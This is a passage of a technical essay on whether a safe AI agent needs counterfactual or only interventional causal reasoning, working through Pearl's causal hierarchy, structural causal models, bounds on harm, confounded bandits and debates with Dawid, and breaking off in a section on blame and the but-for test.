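# Does a safe agent need counterfactual reasoning, or is interventional reasoning enough?

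## Three kinds of causal question

Causal reasoning deals with three kinds of question: which things occur together, what will happen if someone acts, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these in a hierarchy, the "ladder of causation", whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gave an early technical statement of this hierarchy, in which each level requires more detailed information than the one below.

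The top rung, counterfactual reasoning, matters to AI safety because several proposals for safe agents refer to it. On one common account, an agent harms a person when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Legal tests of blame depend on whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act. Proposals about an agent's incentives, or about its willingness to accept correction and shutdown, often contain similar conditions. Experiments measure what tends to happen under each action, but they generally do not settle what would have happened to a particular person under an action nobody took. So if a safe agent needs counterfactual reasoning, trial and error may never supply everything it needs.

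A question on rung one is whether, among people with headaches, those who took an aspirin are less likely to still have a headache an hour later. A survey can answer that by estimating a conditional probability, P(y | x), the probability that Y has the value y among the cases where X has the value x. This probability could easily mislead a person deciding whether to take an aspirin, because people with bad headaches are probably more likely to take one, and bad headaches last longer.

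A rung-two question is "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" Here someone sets X regardless of its usual causes. Pearl uses the do operator to distinguish this from observing X, and writes the probability of the outcome as P(y | do(x)). A randomised trial estimates this quantity because who gets the aspirin depends on a coin flip, not on how severe the headache is.

A rung-three question is "I took an aspirin and my headache went. Was it the aspirin?" It concerns one person on one afternoon, and answering it requires supposing that the person did not take the aspirin. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes such quantities as the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. He says trials do not answer these questions because nobody can re-run an experiment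 on people who received a drug to see how they would have fared without it.

The difference between the lower two rungs is the difference between correlation and causation, and it can reverse a decision. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic with two treatments. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom would recover on either treatment, and treatment 1 to everyone else. With the example's one free parameter set at 0.2, the clinic's records show 25% of patients recovering on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0. Yet 40% of patients would recover if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, and only 20% if it gave everyone treatment 1. An agent that learned only from the records would therefore pick treatment 1, whereas an agent that ran a trial would find that treatment 0 is better.

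### Structural causal models

To state exactly how rung three differs from rung two, one needs a description of the mechanisms behind the data. The standard description is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

- a set V of variables that the model explains;
- a set U of noise terms, which stand for everything outside the model that makes a difference;
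- an equation Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ) for each variable in V, giving its value as a function of its direct causes paᵢ and its noise uᵢ;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the noise.

They also assume that no variable is a cause of itself, directly or through others.

All the randomness in such a model comes from the noise terms. Once each has a value, the equations determine every other variable in turn. A complete setting u of the noise therefore represents an individual case, such as one patient, with a given constitution, on a given day.

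The intervention do(X=x) deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x in its place, and leaves the other equations and P(U) alone. Solving the altered equations for individual u gives the potential outcome Y(x), the outcome that this individual would have if X were x. Each rung then corresponds to a different sum over individuals:

- Rung one: P(Y=y) is the total of P(u) over every u for which the original equations give Y=y.
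- Rung two: P(Y=y | do(X=x)) is the total of P(u) over every u with Y(x)=y.
- Rung three: P(Y(x)=y, Y(x′)=y′) is the total of P(u) over every u with both Y(x)=y and Y(x′)=y′.

The rung-three sum needs two potential outcomes of the same individual at once, whereas the rung-two sums consider each action separately. Someone who knows every rung-two sum knows how many people recover with a treatment and how many recover without it, but may not know whether the same people recover in both cases.

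### Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual

Given a complete model, Pearl's way of answering a counterfactual question has three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what actually happened.
2. Action: replace the equation for X with the hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: solve the altered equations, keeping the inferred noise.

A set of lecture slides, the University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals*, works through the steps for a student called Joe. In the model, encouragement X affects both homework H and exam score Y, and homework also affects the score:

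H = 0.5X + U_H

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

Joe had X = 0.5, did homework H = 1 and scored Y = 1.5. What would he have scored with twice the homework? Abduction gives U_H = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and U_Y = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. The action step replaces the equation for H with H = 2. Prediction gives Y = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9, so Joe would have scored 0.4 higher. U_Y stands for everything else that affected Joe's score (talent, sleep, luck with the questions), and the procedure keeps it unchanged.

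Often the evidence e leaves several settings of the noise open. The first step then replaces P(u) with P(u | e), and the answer is a weighted count:

P(Y(x)=y | e) = the total of P(u | e) over every u with Y(x)=y.

Abduction distinguishes a counterfactual from a forecast of an action's effect on a new case. A forecast for a new student draws new noise from P(U), while a counterfactual about Joe reuses Joe's noise. The introductory post *What is a counterfactual* illustrates this with a dice game. To work out how a round would have gone if something in it had been different, one has to know whether the same roll would have come up or a new one. That depends on how the game produces its randomness, which cannot be inferred from the odds.

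### A pill that changes nothing on average

The three steps assume that someone already has the right equations. Bareinboim and colleagues, adapting a construction of Pearl's, show how much depends on that assumption.

Let X = 1 if a patient takes a pill and Y = 1 if the patient recovers; those who do not recover die. Two noise terms, U₁ and U₂, are independent fair coin flips. In both models patients take the pill according to U₁, so X = U₁. The models differ in the equation for recovery:

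Model A: Y = U₂

Model B: Y = X·U₂ + (1 − X)(1 − U₂)

In model A the pill has no effect on any patient. In model B it saves the patients with U₂ = 1, who would die without it, and kills the patients with U₂ = 0, who would recover without it.

| U₂ | Share of patients | Model A, no pill | Model A, pill | Model B, no pill | Model B, pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | recovers | recovers | dies | recovers |
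| 0 | 1/2 | dies | dies | recovers | dies |

In both models, an observer who does not intervene sees each of the four combinations of pill or no pill and recovery or death a quarter of the time. A randomised trial also gives the same result in both models, with half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovering, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 1/2. No other experiment on these two variables can distinguish the models.

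Now consider a patient who took the pill and died. Would she have lived without it?

In model A, abduction from X = 1 and Y = 0 gives U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. The action step sets X = 0. Prediction gives Y = U₂ = 0, so she would have died anyway.

In model B, the same evidence gives Y = 1·U₂ + 0 = 0, so U₂ = 0 again. The action step again sets X = 0, but the prediction step now gives Y = 0 + (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1, so she would have lived.

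In symbols, P(Y(0)=1 | X=1, Y=0) is 0 in model A and 1 in model B. The two models make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe or test, but they imply opposite answers to whether the pill killed her.

Many other models also fit the trial results. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use a similar pair of models with an adjustable share, ε. Applied to the pill, their construction starts from model A, where half the patients recover regardless and half die regardless. It then moves a share ε of all patients from "recovers regardless" to "recovers only with the pill", and an equal share from "dies regardless" to "dies only with the pill". The recovery rate stays at 50% with or without the pill for every ε from 0 to 1/2. But the probability that a patient who took the pill and died would have lived without it is 2ε, which can be anywhere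 from 0 to 1. A trial with a million patients would estimate the 50% more precisely but provide no information about ε.

### Loose uses of the word

People often use "counterfactual" for any hypothetical, including an action that an agent is still considering. The tutorial post *Causal Inference 3* calls the word overloaded for this sort of reason. Suppose an agent compares opening a valve with leaving it shut. The agent has seen no outcome yet, so it has none to explain or undo. It needs P(flood | do(open)) and P(flood | do(shut)), which both belong to rung two, even though at most one of those futures will happen and the other could naturally be called counterfactual. Much of what AI researchers call counterfactual reasoning is planning of this kind, and an agent that can experiment can learn to do it.

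Barbero and Sandu (2023), in *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals*, offer a cleaner test than the grammar of the sentence. It turns on whether the evidence comes from the world after the intervention or from the world without it. "If we treated this patient, how likely would he be to abandon the treatment after developing a side effect?" conditions on something that people would see after treating him, and it belongs to rung two. "How likely is it that a subject who died after treatment would have recovered without it?" conditions on a death in the actual world and then changes the treatment that preceded it. That is rung three. (Evidence that the action cannot affect, such as the patient's age, does not lift a question to rung three. A trial can simply report results by age.)

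According to Barbero and Sandu, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that Pearl had not justified separating the second rung from the third, and Pearl replied that the difference might not be obvious in his popular book but was strong in a specific technical sense. Barbero and Sandu side with Maudlin on some points. Maudlin may well be right about the terminology, since a do-statement is already a claim about what would happen under a supposition. But models A and B in the pill example have all the same rung-two probabilities and differ in a rung-three probability, so the two rungs contain different information whatever they are called.

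A deeper doubt is whether a question that no experiment can settle has an answer. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that the statistician Philip Dawid has expressed scepticism about the third rung. They hold that if some set of mechanisms, known or unknown, produces the data, every rung-three probability has a definite value. This seems reasonable in the pill case. If U₂ stands for a gene, there is a fact about which patients carry it, even if nobody has checked.

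### The causal hierarchy theorem

The pill example is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one rung leaves some question on the rung above unanswered.

The statement in symbols takes two definitions. Write M ~ᵢ M′ when the models M and M′ have the same variables V and agree on every probability at rung i. For i < j, rung j *collapses* to rung i at the true model M* if

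for every model M: M* ~ᵢ M implies M* ~ⱼ M.

If rung three collapsed to rung two at M*, an investigator could build any model that fitted all the experiments and read correct counterfactuals off it, even if its equations were wrong. With λ for the uniform (Lebesgue) measure over models, the theorem is

λ({M* : rung j collapses to rung i at M* for some i < j}) = 0.

"Almost every" refers here to volume in a space of models. Bareinboim and colleagues consider a finite number of variables, each with finitely many values, so a model's rung-three probabilities form a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each list is a point in a finite-dimensional space, and models with the same list count as one point. The models where a collapse occurs take up no volume in that space, much as a line takes up no area in a square. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has probability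 zero of being one of them.

Models in which experiments determine every counterfactual do exist, even though they have zero probability. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it, so Y = X. Two experiments show that Y is always 1 under do(X=1) and always 0 under do(X=0). Noise therefore cannot change how Y responds to X, and every counterfactual follows from these results. By contrast, there is no model in which observations (rung one) determine the results of all interventions (rung two).

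The argument for the upper two rungs generalises the pill example. We can take two settings of the noise that give different values for some potential outcome, and swap those values with a small probability. A careful swap leaves every experimental result unchanged but changes some joint probability of potential outcomes. This requires only that some dependence between the variables really involves chance, which is true of almost every model.

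The theorem guarantees at least one open counterfactual question per model, but it does not imply that the particular question someone cares about is open. It also concerns inference from data alone. An investigator who makes assumptions about the mechanisms, or runs an experiment suited to the question, can sometimes bound a counterfactual quantity or even determine it exactly. The smooth distribution is a mathematical device, not a finding about the world. Engineers build deterministic systems on purpose, and Bareinboim and colleagues accept that in parts of physics and molecular biology scientists know the mechanisms well enough to compute any counterfactual directly. An agent acting in software that it can reset, random seed included, may be able to do the same, but an agent dealing with patients, customers or voters cannot.

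Ibeling and Icard show that an agent cannot, in general, verify by experiment that it is in one of the fortunate cases. They consider an idealised learner that can sample every conceivable experiment at every step, forever. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of tests converges on it whenever it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed bound at every stage. Even by this lenient standard, no hypothesis that would allow arbitrary counterfactual inferences from observations and experiments is verifiable. They also show that the gap affects specific quantities of practical interest, including the probability that an exposure was necessary for an outcome that followed it, which is the quantity that matters for the patient who took the pill. So an agent that answers such questions from experimental data relies on an assumption that must be supported by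 something else, such as knowledge of biology or of the agent's own code.

### Three readings of the title question

"Does a safe agent need counterfactual reasoning?" can mean at least three things, and arguments for one do not carry over to the others.

On the *definition* reading, the standard of safety refers to counterfactuals. Suppose a machine that hands out the pill must never kill a patient who would have lived without it. The machine meets this standard in model A but violates it with half of its patients in model B, although the machine is the same in both and need not represent anything about causes. A machine that never dispensed the pill would meet the standard in either model without any reasoning. A counterfactual definition of safety therefore does not show that the agent must reason counterfactually. It does create a problem for whoever certifies the agent, because no trial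 of the pill can distinguish a machine that meets the standard from one that violates it with half of its patients.

On the *knowledge* reading, the agent must have information that separates models like A and B, so the causal hierarchy theorem applies. Such information can matter for ordinary decisions as well as for assigning blame afterwards, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with an invented case about an AI physician and a human doctor. Among patients who choose for themselves, 90% of those who pick the AI survive and 80% of those who pick the doctor do. If everyone had to see the AI, 89% would survive, compared with 94% if everyone had to see the doctor. The AI therefore looks better in the records, but the doctor would look better in a trial. Yet patients inclined towards the doctor would do better with the AI (85% against 80%), and patients inclined towards the AI would do better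 with the doctor (98% against 90%). Giving each patient the option they would not have chosen raises survival to 95%. These last comparisons are on rung three because they combine what a patient would naturally choose with how the same patient would fare under the other choice. A trial that recorded each patient's preference before assigning treatment at random could still measure them, so some rung-three quantities can be found by experiment.

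On the *computation* reading, the agent must be able to carry out abduction, action and prediction. With a complete model, this need not be especially hard, since the agent only has to update the noise and solve the equations again. It can be harder with partial information. In *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024) studied how hard it is to decide whether any structural causal model satisfies a given list of constraints. When the constraints may add probabilities and sum over the values of variables, the task gets harder at each rung, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. When they may also multiply probabilities, the task is equally hard on all three rungs. How much harder counterfactual reasoning is than the other kinds, if at all, therefore depends on the form of the constraints.

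An agent that can compute answers to counterfactual questions but lacks the knowledge to get them right deserves some suspicion. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved that every structural causal model can be matched on all three rungs by one whose equations are neural networks. They also proved that the hierarchy theorem still holds for these networks, so training one to match the data at a lower rung almost never guarantees the right answers higher up. A network fitted to the pill trial could end up as model A, model B, or anything in between, and fit the data perfectly in each case. Asked about the patient who died, it would return a definite probability, but the trial data would provide no evidence about whether that probability was correct.

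## When an experiment can stand in for a counterfactual

An agent that needs a counterfactual quantity but can learn only from experiments may be able to use an interventional quantity or procedure instead. There are four kinds of interventional substitute.

- Identification under an added assumption. The investigator assumes something about the mechanisms that, together with the data, fixes the answer exactly. Someone who assumes that a pill never hurts anyone can compute from a trial how many patients it helps.
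- Bounds. The investigator works out the whole range of answers that fit the data. If 98% of patients recover with a pill, it cannot be killing more than 2% of them.
- Realisation. The investigator designs an experiment that samples the counterfactual quantity itself. Asking patients which treatment they would choose, and then assigning treatments by coin flip, shows how people who wanted one treatment fare on the other.
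- Redefinition. The investigator gives up the counterfactual target and adopts a measurable one, such as "the pill does not lower the recovery rate" in place of "the pill kills nobody who would have lived".

### Assuming that the action never hurts anyone

Suppose the action and the outcome each have two values, as with the pill. The noise may contain any number of factors, but they affect the outcome only by determining how the patient would respond to each option. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, therefore replace the noise with a single variable with four values, one for each way of responding.

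| Response type | Without the pill | With the pill | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers regardless | recovers | recovers | a |
| Pill helps | dies | recovers | b |
| Pill harms | recovers | dies | h |
| Dies regardless | dies | dies | n |

Write p₀ for P(Y(0)=1), the recovery rate without the pill, and p₁ for P(Y(1)=1), the recovery rate with it. A trial measures both, which gives p₀ = a + h and p₁ = a + b. The four shares also add up to 1. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the trial leaves one number open. If we take h as the open number, the rest follow from it:

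a = p₀ − h

b = p₁ − p₀ + h

n = 1 − p₁ − h

Monotonicity, the assumption that the action never makes anyone's outcome worse, supplies the missing number by setting h = 0. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which 40% of patients survive without a treatment and 60% survive with it. Under monotonicity, the treatment saves 20% of patients, 40% survive either way and 40% die either way. One third of the treated survivors (20 out of 60) would therefore have died without the treatment. But the same trial results also fit a treatment that saves 50% of patients and kills 30%, in which case five sixths of the treated survivors would have died without it.

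A trial can refute monotonicity, since a treatment that lowers the survival rate must be harming someone, but it cannot confirm it. The assumption is also close to useless for establishing that a treatment is safe, because it assumes that nobody is harmed, which is what the trial was meant to find out. It is more helpful for questions about benefit or credit, where there may be good independent reasons to think the treatment is harmless. It has less power when outcomes are graded or continuous, where, as Wu and Wang note, it generally does not determine the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes.

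Other assumptions can also let an experiment stand in for a counterfactual. Often an investigator knows which variables influence which, but not the equations. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, give an algorithm that takes a causal diagram of these influences and a list of the available observations and experiments. It either returns a formula for a counterfactual quantity or establishes that none exists.

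### Bounds on the share of people harmed

Without monotonicity, the equations above still limit h, because no share can be negative. From a ≥ 0 it follows that h ≤ p₀, and from n ≥ 0 that h ≤ 1 − p₁. From b ≥ 0 it follows that h ≥ p₀ − p₁. Putting these together with h ≥ 0:

max(0, P(Y(0)=1) − P(Y(1)=1)) ≤ P(Y(0)=1, Y(1)=0) ≤ min(P(Y(0)=1), P(Y(1)=0)).

Every value of h in this range gives four valid shares that reproduce the trial results, so the trial alone cannot narrow the range further.

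For the pill of the previous section, p₀ and p₁ are both 1/2, so the share of patients whom the pill kills lies between 0 and 1/2. The share is 0 in model A, where the pill does nothing, and 1/2 in model B. These bounds are about as wide as they can be, but they can be tight when outcomes are more predictable. If 99% of patients recover without a pill and 98% with it, the pill harms between 1% and 2% of them, which may be all a regulator needs to know.

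Balke and Pearl's own example also gives a narrow range of answers. Bob comes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. One evening both are absent. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If Bob does the same as Ann except when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite, his absence tonight shows that he is not angry, so he would certainly have come. If instead he never does the opposite out of spite, which is monotonicity again, the probability that he would have come is 8/9. These are the two extremes, so the probability is between 89% and 100% whatever Bob's reasons are.

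Records of what patients choose for themselves can narrow the range further. Let r be the recovery rate among patients who choose freely whether to take the pill, and suppose they come from the same population as the trial. Any patient who recovers under free choice but would die if given the pill must have declined it, and is therefore someone the pill would harm. If r is greater than p₁, such patients make up at least r − p₁ of the population, so the pill harms at least that share. By the same reasoning, if r is less than p₀, the pill harms at least p₀ − r. The records also add an upper limit. Any patient whom the pill would harm appears in them as someone who either recovered without it or died with it, so h cannot exceed the combined share of those two groups. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the full set of such limits in 2000.

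In the original pill example this does not help, because patients choose at random and r is also 1/2. But if patients have some idea which option suits them, and 80% of those who choose freely recover, then the pill would kill at least 30% of the population, which rules out model A. If everyone who chose freely recovered, h would have to be exactly 1/2, as in model B.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes a hypothetical education programme that has an average effect of about zero, yet bounds show that it benefits between 12% and 23% of students. A trial with equal success rates in both groups could not have produced the 12% on its own, because its lower bound would be zero. A higher lower bound requires additional data like these records, or an additional assumption.

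### Recording what the agent was about to do

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) showed how to sample some counterfactual quantities directly. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. An unobserved confounder is a hidden factor that influences both the choice and the payoff.

One example is a casino with two slot machines. Two hidden factors, including whether the gambler is drunk, affect both which machine a gambler is drawn to and how often each machine pays out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, on either machine, gamblers win 15% of the time when they follow their inclination and 30% of the time when a coin flip decides which machine they play.

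An agent that only randomises will find no difference between the machines, so it will have no reason to prefer one. Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that plays each option in proportion to how likely it currently seems to be the best, never gets past 30%.

Suppose the agent now records, before each coin flip, which machine it was about to play, and that it was about to play each machine half the time. Its 30% win rate on machine 1 is then an average over two kinds of round. When it was about to play machine 1 anyway, it wins 15% of the time on that machine, so when it was about to play machine 2, it must win 45% of the time on machine 1. The same reasoning applies to machine 2, where it wins 45% of the time when it was about to play machine 1. The agent should therefore always switch to the other machine, and it will win 45% of the time.

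In general, with x for the agent's inclination, the rule is to choose the action a that maximises

E[Y(a) | X = x].

The agent learns these values by keeping a separate estimate for each pair of inclination and action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions in which each action affects the next situation.

Whether this counts as counterfactual reasoning depends on a convention. In Pearl's notation, the expression is on rung three, like the comparisons between the AI physician and the human doctor. Wu and Wang place such quantities on rung two because only the separate outcome distributions matter within a group of people who share an inclination. They treat the inclination as another fact about the case, like a patient's age. Under either convention, a trial can estimate the quantity if it records inclinations, and generally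 cannot otherwise.

The method needs an inclination that forms before the action and that someone can read, and it needs permission to override that inclination. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) retells the casino story with rich and poor patients, and notes that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, give a general answer to when an experiment can stand in for a counterfactual. They call a quantity realisable if an experimenter can draw samples from its distribution through some sequence of physical actions. The experimenter may pick a new case, measure a variable, or randomise a variable. In suitable settings, the experimenter may also randomise the value that one mechanism receives while the other mechanisms still receive the variable's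 natural value. The casino agent does this when it records its inclination and then lets a coin decide what the machine receives.

Each case can physically go through a given mechanism only once, which limits when an experiment can stand in for a counterfactual. Even if an antidote reversed a drug's effects, the patient might have developed a tolerance by then, which would in effect make them a new case with unknown noise.

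They derive a criterion from this constraint, using a list of every potential outcome in the quantity and everything upstream that each outcome depends on. Each item in the list is labelled with the interventions that affect it. If the experimenter can randomise every variable separately for each of its direct effects, the quantity is realisable exactly when no variable appears in the list twice with different labels.

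- The casino quantity involves the natural choice X and the payoff Y(a). Each appears once, so an experiment can sample it.
- The share of patients harmed involves both Y(0) and Y(1), the same variable under two interventions. No experiment can sample it, whatever the causal diagram.
- Whether the patient who took the pill and died would have lived without it involves her actual outcome Y and also Y(0). That fails for the same reason.

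An experiment can sometimes show the outcomes of two different actions in the same individual. Suppose a drug affects the heart and the kidneys by separate routes, and a doctor can control the dose that reaches each organ. The doctor can then observe one patient's heart at a high dose and kidneys at a low dose. If the drug instead acts on both organs by raising blood pressure, this experiment is impossible, because the patient would need to have two blood pressures at once.

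More elaborate experiments of this sort can improve decisions. Raghavan and Bareinboim invent an example in which a woman wants to limit her time on a social media platform that exploits her moods. If she uses whichever device she feels inclined to use, her phone or her computer, she keeps to her limit on 65% of evenings. Choosing the device at random raises this to 70%, and taking her recorded inclination into account raises it to 75%. She reaches 80% by also logging in on a random device to see which advertisements appear before deciding which device to use. In their simulations, a standard algorithm that treated her inclination and the advertisements as ordinary background information did much worse, so how an agent uses such data matters as well as whether it has them.

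Park and Lee study which of these actions an agent should try. In their version of the bandit problem, the agent can send different values of the same variable to different mechanisms if its stated experimental abilities allow it. Their algorithm uses the causal diagram to discard actions that are equivalent to others or can never beat them, which leaves the agent less to explore, and it always keeps at least one optimal action. But the agent has to know the diagram and its own abilities, since a counterfactual that is well defined mathematically may not correspond to anything the agent can do.

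Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* that, if the only assumption is a causal diagram, no combination of realisable experiments can determine the exact value of a quantity that no single experiment can sample. Exact answers to questions such as how many patients the pill harms therefore require a stronger assumption, like monotonicity.

The new kind of data can still narrow the bounds. Suppose a trial records patients' inclinations and finds that, among those inclined to take a pill, 40% die with it and 10% die without it. At least 30 of every 40 deaths with the pill are then due to it, so there is at least a 75% probability that a patient who chose the pill and died would have lived without it. In the same paper's simulated counselling programme for addiction, ordinary data left even the sign of the average benefit open, at between −1.3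 and 1.6 on the example's scale. Splitting participants by whether they would normally have received counselling put the average benefit between 5.7 and 11.6 for those who would not have, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would, which showed that the programme was counselling the wrong people.

### Replay with the noise held fixed

The constraint that each case goes through a mechanism only once does not apply to a simulator. A programmer can save the state, run the simulation with one action, restore the state along with the random seed, and run it again with another. This gives Y(0) and Y(1) for the same case, so repeating it over many cases measures h directly. (The programmer has to make sure that the random numbers stay matched. If one action uses up an extra draw, every later event in that run gets different luck.)

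Replay measures a property of the simulator. A simulator could implement the pill as model A or as model B and match every trial of the real pill either way. On replay, the pill would harm nobody under model A and half of all patients under model B. Replay is therefore decisive when the system of interest is itself software, but otherwise it is only as good as the simulator's equations.

*WhatIf* (2026) applies the idea to robots that handle objects. After an action, its model infers the mass, friction, contacts and disturbances that would explain what happened, and then predicts the result of a different action under the same conditions. It adds the predicted difference between the two actions' results to the observed result, so errors that affect both predictions equally cancel out. This is Pearl's abduction, action and prediction with a learned model. The inferred conditions are only approximate,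 and a physical robot cannot rerun the episode to check them.

### Measuring something else instead

Redefinition is the substitute that is easiest to carry out and also to get wrong. Replacing "the pill kills nobody who would have lived" with "the pill does not lower the recovery rate" gives a standard that researchers can check with any trial. Models A and B both meet it. Studying narrower groups of patients helps only if the groups separate the people who benefit from those who do not. Wu and Wang imagine ten people who look alike on every recorded characteristic. A treatment improves the outcome by 1 for five of them and worsens it by 0.8 for the other five. The average effect is +0.1, so a rule based on averages would treat all ten.

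Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2025 paper describes a case where replacing a counterfactual measure with simpler ones fails, although an experiment could have measured the counterfactual directly. A college screens applicants with two models, one for admission and one for financial aid. It wants to ensure that applicants who pass the admission screening but are refused aid would still have been refused aid if they had been of another race. This involves one model's decision given one race and the other model's decision given another, so the college uses simpler measures instead. It submits test applications under names that suggest one race or the other. It then penalises differences between the races in how often the aid model refuses applicants, and in how often applicants pass the admission screening but are refused aid. In 1,000 simulations, nearly half of the resulting classifiers still had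 a discrimination score above 5% on the original measure. The college could have sampled that measure directly by sending each model the same application under a different name. Classifiers trained this way nearly always met the 5% standard.

Wu and Wang conclude that measurable targets of this kind address different questions from the counterfactual ones and cannot generally replace them. That seems right, though the measurable question is sometimes the better one. A health service choosing one policy for a whole population may reasonably care about the average. The same choice between questions arises for effects that run through only some causal paths. Anyone who redefines a safety standard needs to argue that the new standard protects what the old one was meant to protect, since the data cannot show that.

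### Dawid's objection

Philip Dawid would make redefinition the general rule. In a 2000 paper, he called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and argued that causal inference should do without them. In his view, choosing an action requires only the distribution of outcomes under each option, so two models that agree on all of those distributions are equally good guides to action. If an analysis gives different answers for the two models, its conclusion depends on an assumption that no data could correct. The dispute resurfaced in 2023, when Dawid and Stephen Senn disagreed with Scott Mueller and Pearl about medical treatment decisions.

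Part of the objection concerns the four response types. Saying that a patient is of the type "pill harms" implies that something about her already determines what would happen with the pill and without it. Pearl assumes that such facts exist, even if nobody can observe them, but Dawid replies that in many cases they don't.

Raghavan and Bareinboim defend counterfactual reasoning by pointing out that experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities, contrary to Dawid's claim that nobody can ever observe them. They are right, but by their own criterion no experiment can measure the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1). Evidence can still rule out some claims about that distribution. For example, a trial in which 98% of patients recover with a pill refutes the claim that the pill harms 30% of them. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives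 the more practical defence that concepts such as harm, credit and individual fairness are defined using counterfactuals. Society is unlikely to give these concepts up just because statisticians cannot measure them.

De Lara nevertheless accepts that the untestable part of a model is arbitrary, and proposes treating it openly as a choice. His method splits a causal model into two parts. The first is the outcome distributions under each action, which experiments can usually test. The second is how one individual's outcomes under different actions are related. The analyst does not estimate the second part, and can change it without changing the first.

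His example is a drug whose average effect on a health score at dose t is 10 sin(πt/14), with individual scores varying around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Alice takes dose 4 and scores 5, which is 2.8 below the average of 7.8 for that dose. No trial can determine what she would have scored at dose 6, where the average is 9.7, because three different assumptions fit every possible trial. If people keep their rank across doses, she would again be 2.8 below average and score 6.9. If ranks reverse, she would be 2.8 above average and score 12.6. If the scores at the two doses have a correlation of about 0.6, she would score around 8.0, give or take 0.8.

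Stating the choice explicitly is better than hiding it in an equation. The usual practice of adding a noise term to the average commits the analyst to the first answer without saying so. But a company that may choose how outcomes with and without its product are related can still choose the assumption under which the product harmed nobody. A regulator could guard against this by requiring a safety claim to hold under every assumption that fits the data, which means returning to bounds.

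Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, seeks a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. He agrees with Dawid that some systems involve real chance and that modellers should not invent hidden variables to make them deterministic, but he agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals about such systems still have definite probabilities. His proposal applies to causally complete models, which include every cause that matters. Any remaining randomness is then pure chance, so the potential outcomes under different actions are independent.

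This gives a third answer for the pill. If nothing about a patient influences her response, the pill harms 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of patients, and the patient who took it and died would have lived without it with probability 1/2. If a gene determines the response, the model without the gene is incomplete and this answer does not apply. So Beckers replaces an assumption about how a patient's outcomes with and without the pill are related with an assumption that the model leaves nothing out. The new assumption is hard to establish for patients, but more plausible for systems that people have built, such as the computer programs (including AI systems) and manufacturing processes Beckers mentions.

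### Knowledge rather than computation

Counterfactual questions are hard mostly because the agent lacks knowledge. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) examines how much computation counterfactual queries take when the model is fully specified. The standard method builds a "twin network", with one copy of the model's variables for the actual world and one for the hypothetical world, both driven by the same noise. For a large family of standard algorithms, running time depends mainly on how densely the variables are connected, and the paper shows that twinning at most about doubles the measure of this density. The worst-case running time is then roughly the square of that for a rung-one or rung-two query, and on randomly generated models the average gap was often smaller. The harder problems that Dörfler and colleagues analysed arise when the model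 is not given and the task is to decide whether any model fits a list of constraints. An agent that knows the right equations and has enough computing power to plan can therefore usually answer counterfactual questions too, but no amount of computing power would let it compute h from p₀ and p₁ alone.

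## Blame: causing an outcome and choosing badly

A doctor prescribes the pill from the earlier sections, which leaves the recovery rate at 50%, and the patient dies. Her family may want to know whether the pill killed her and whether the doctor chose badly. Both questions are about blame, but answering them requires different causal knowledge. If model B is right, the pill did kill her, but the doctor had only a trial showing no average effect and could hardly have known better. A doctor can also choose badly without causing any injury, by carelessly prescribing a dangerous drug to a patient who turns out to tolerate it.

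### When an act causes an outcome

Under the usual legal test, called the but-for test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer in cases of what philosophers call preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle instead, so by the but-for test Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, even though it plainly did.

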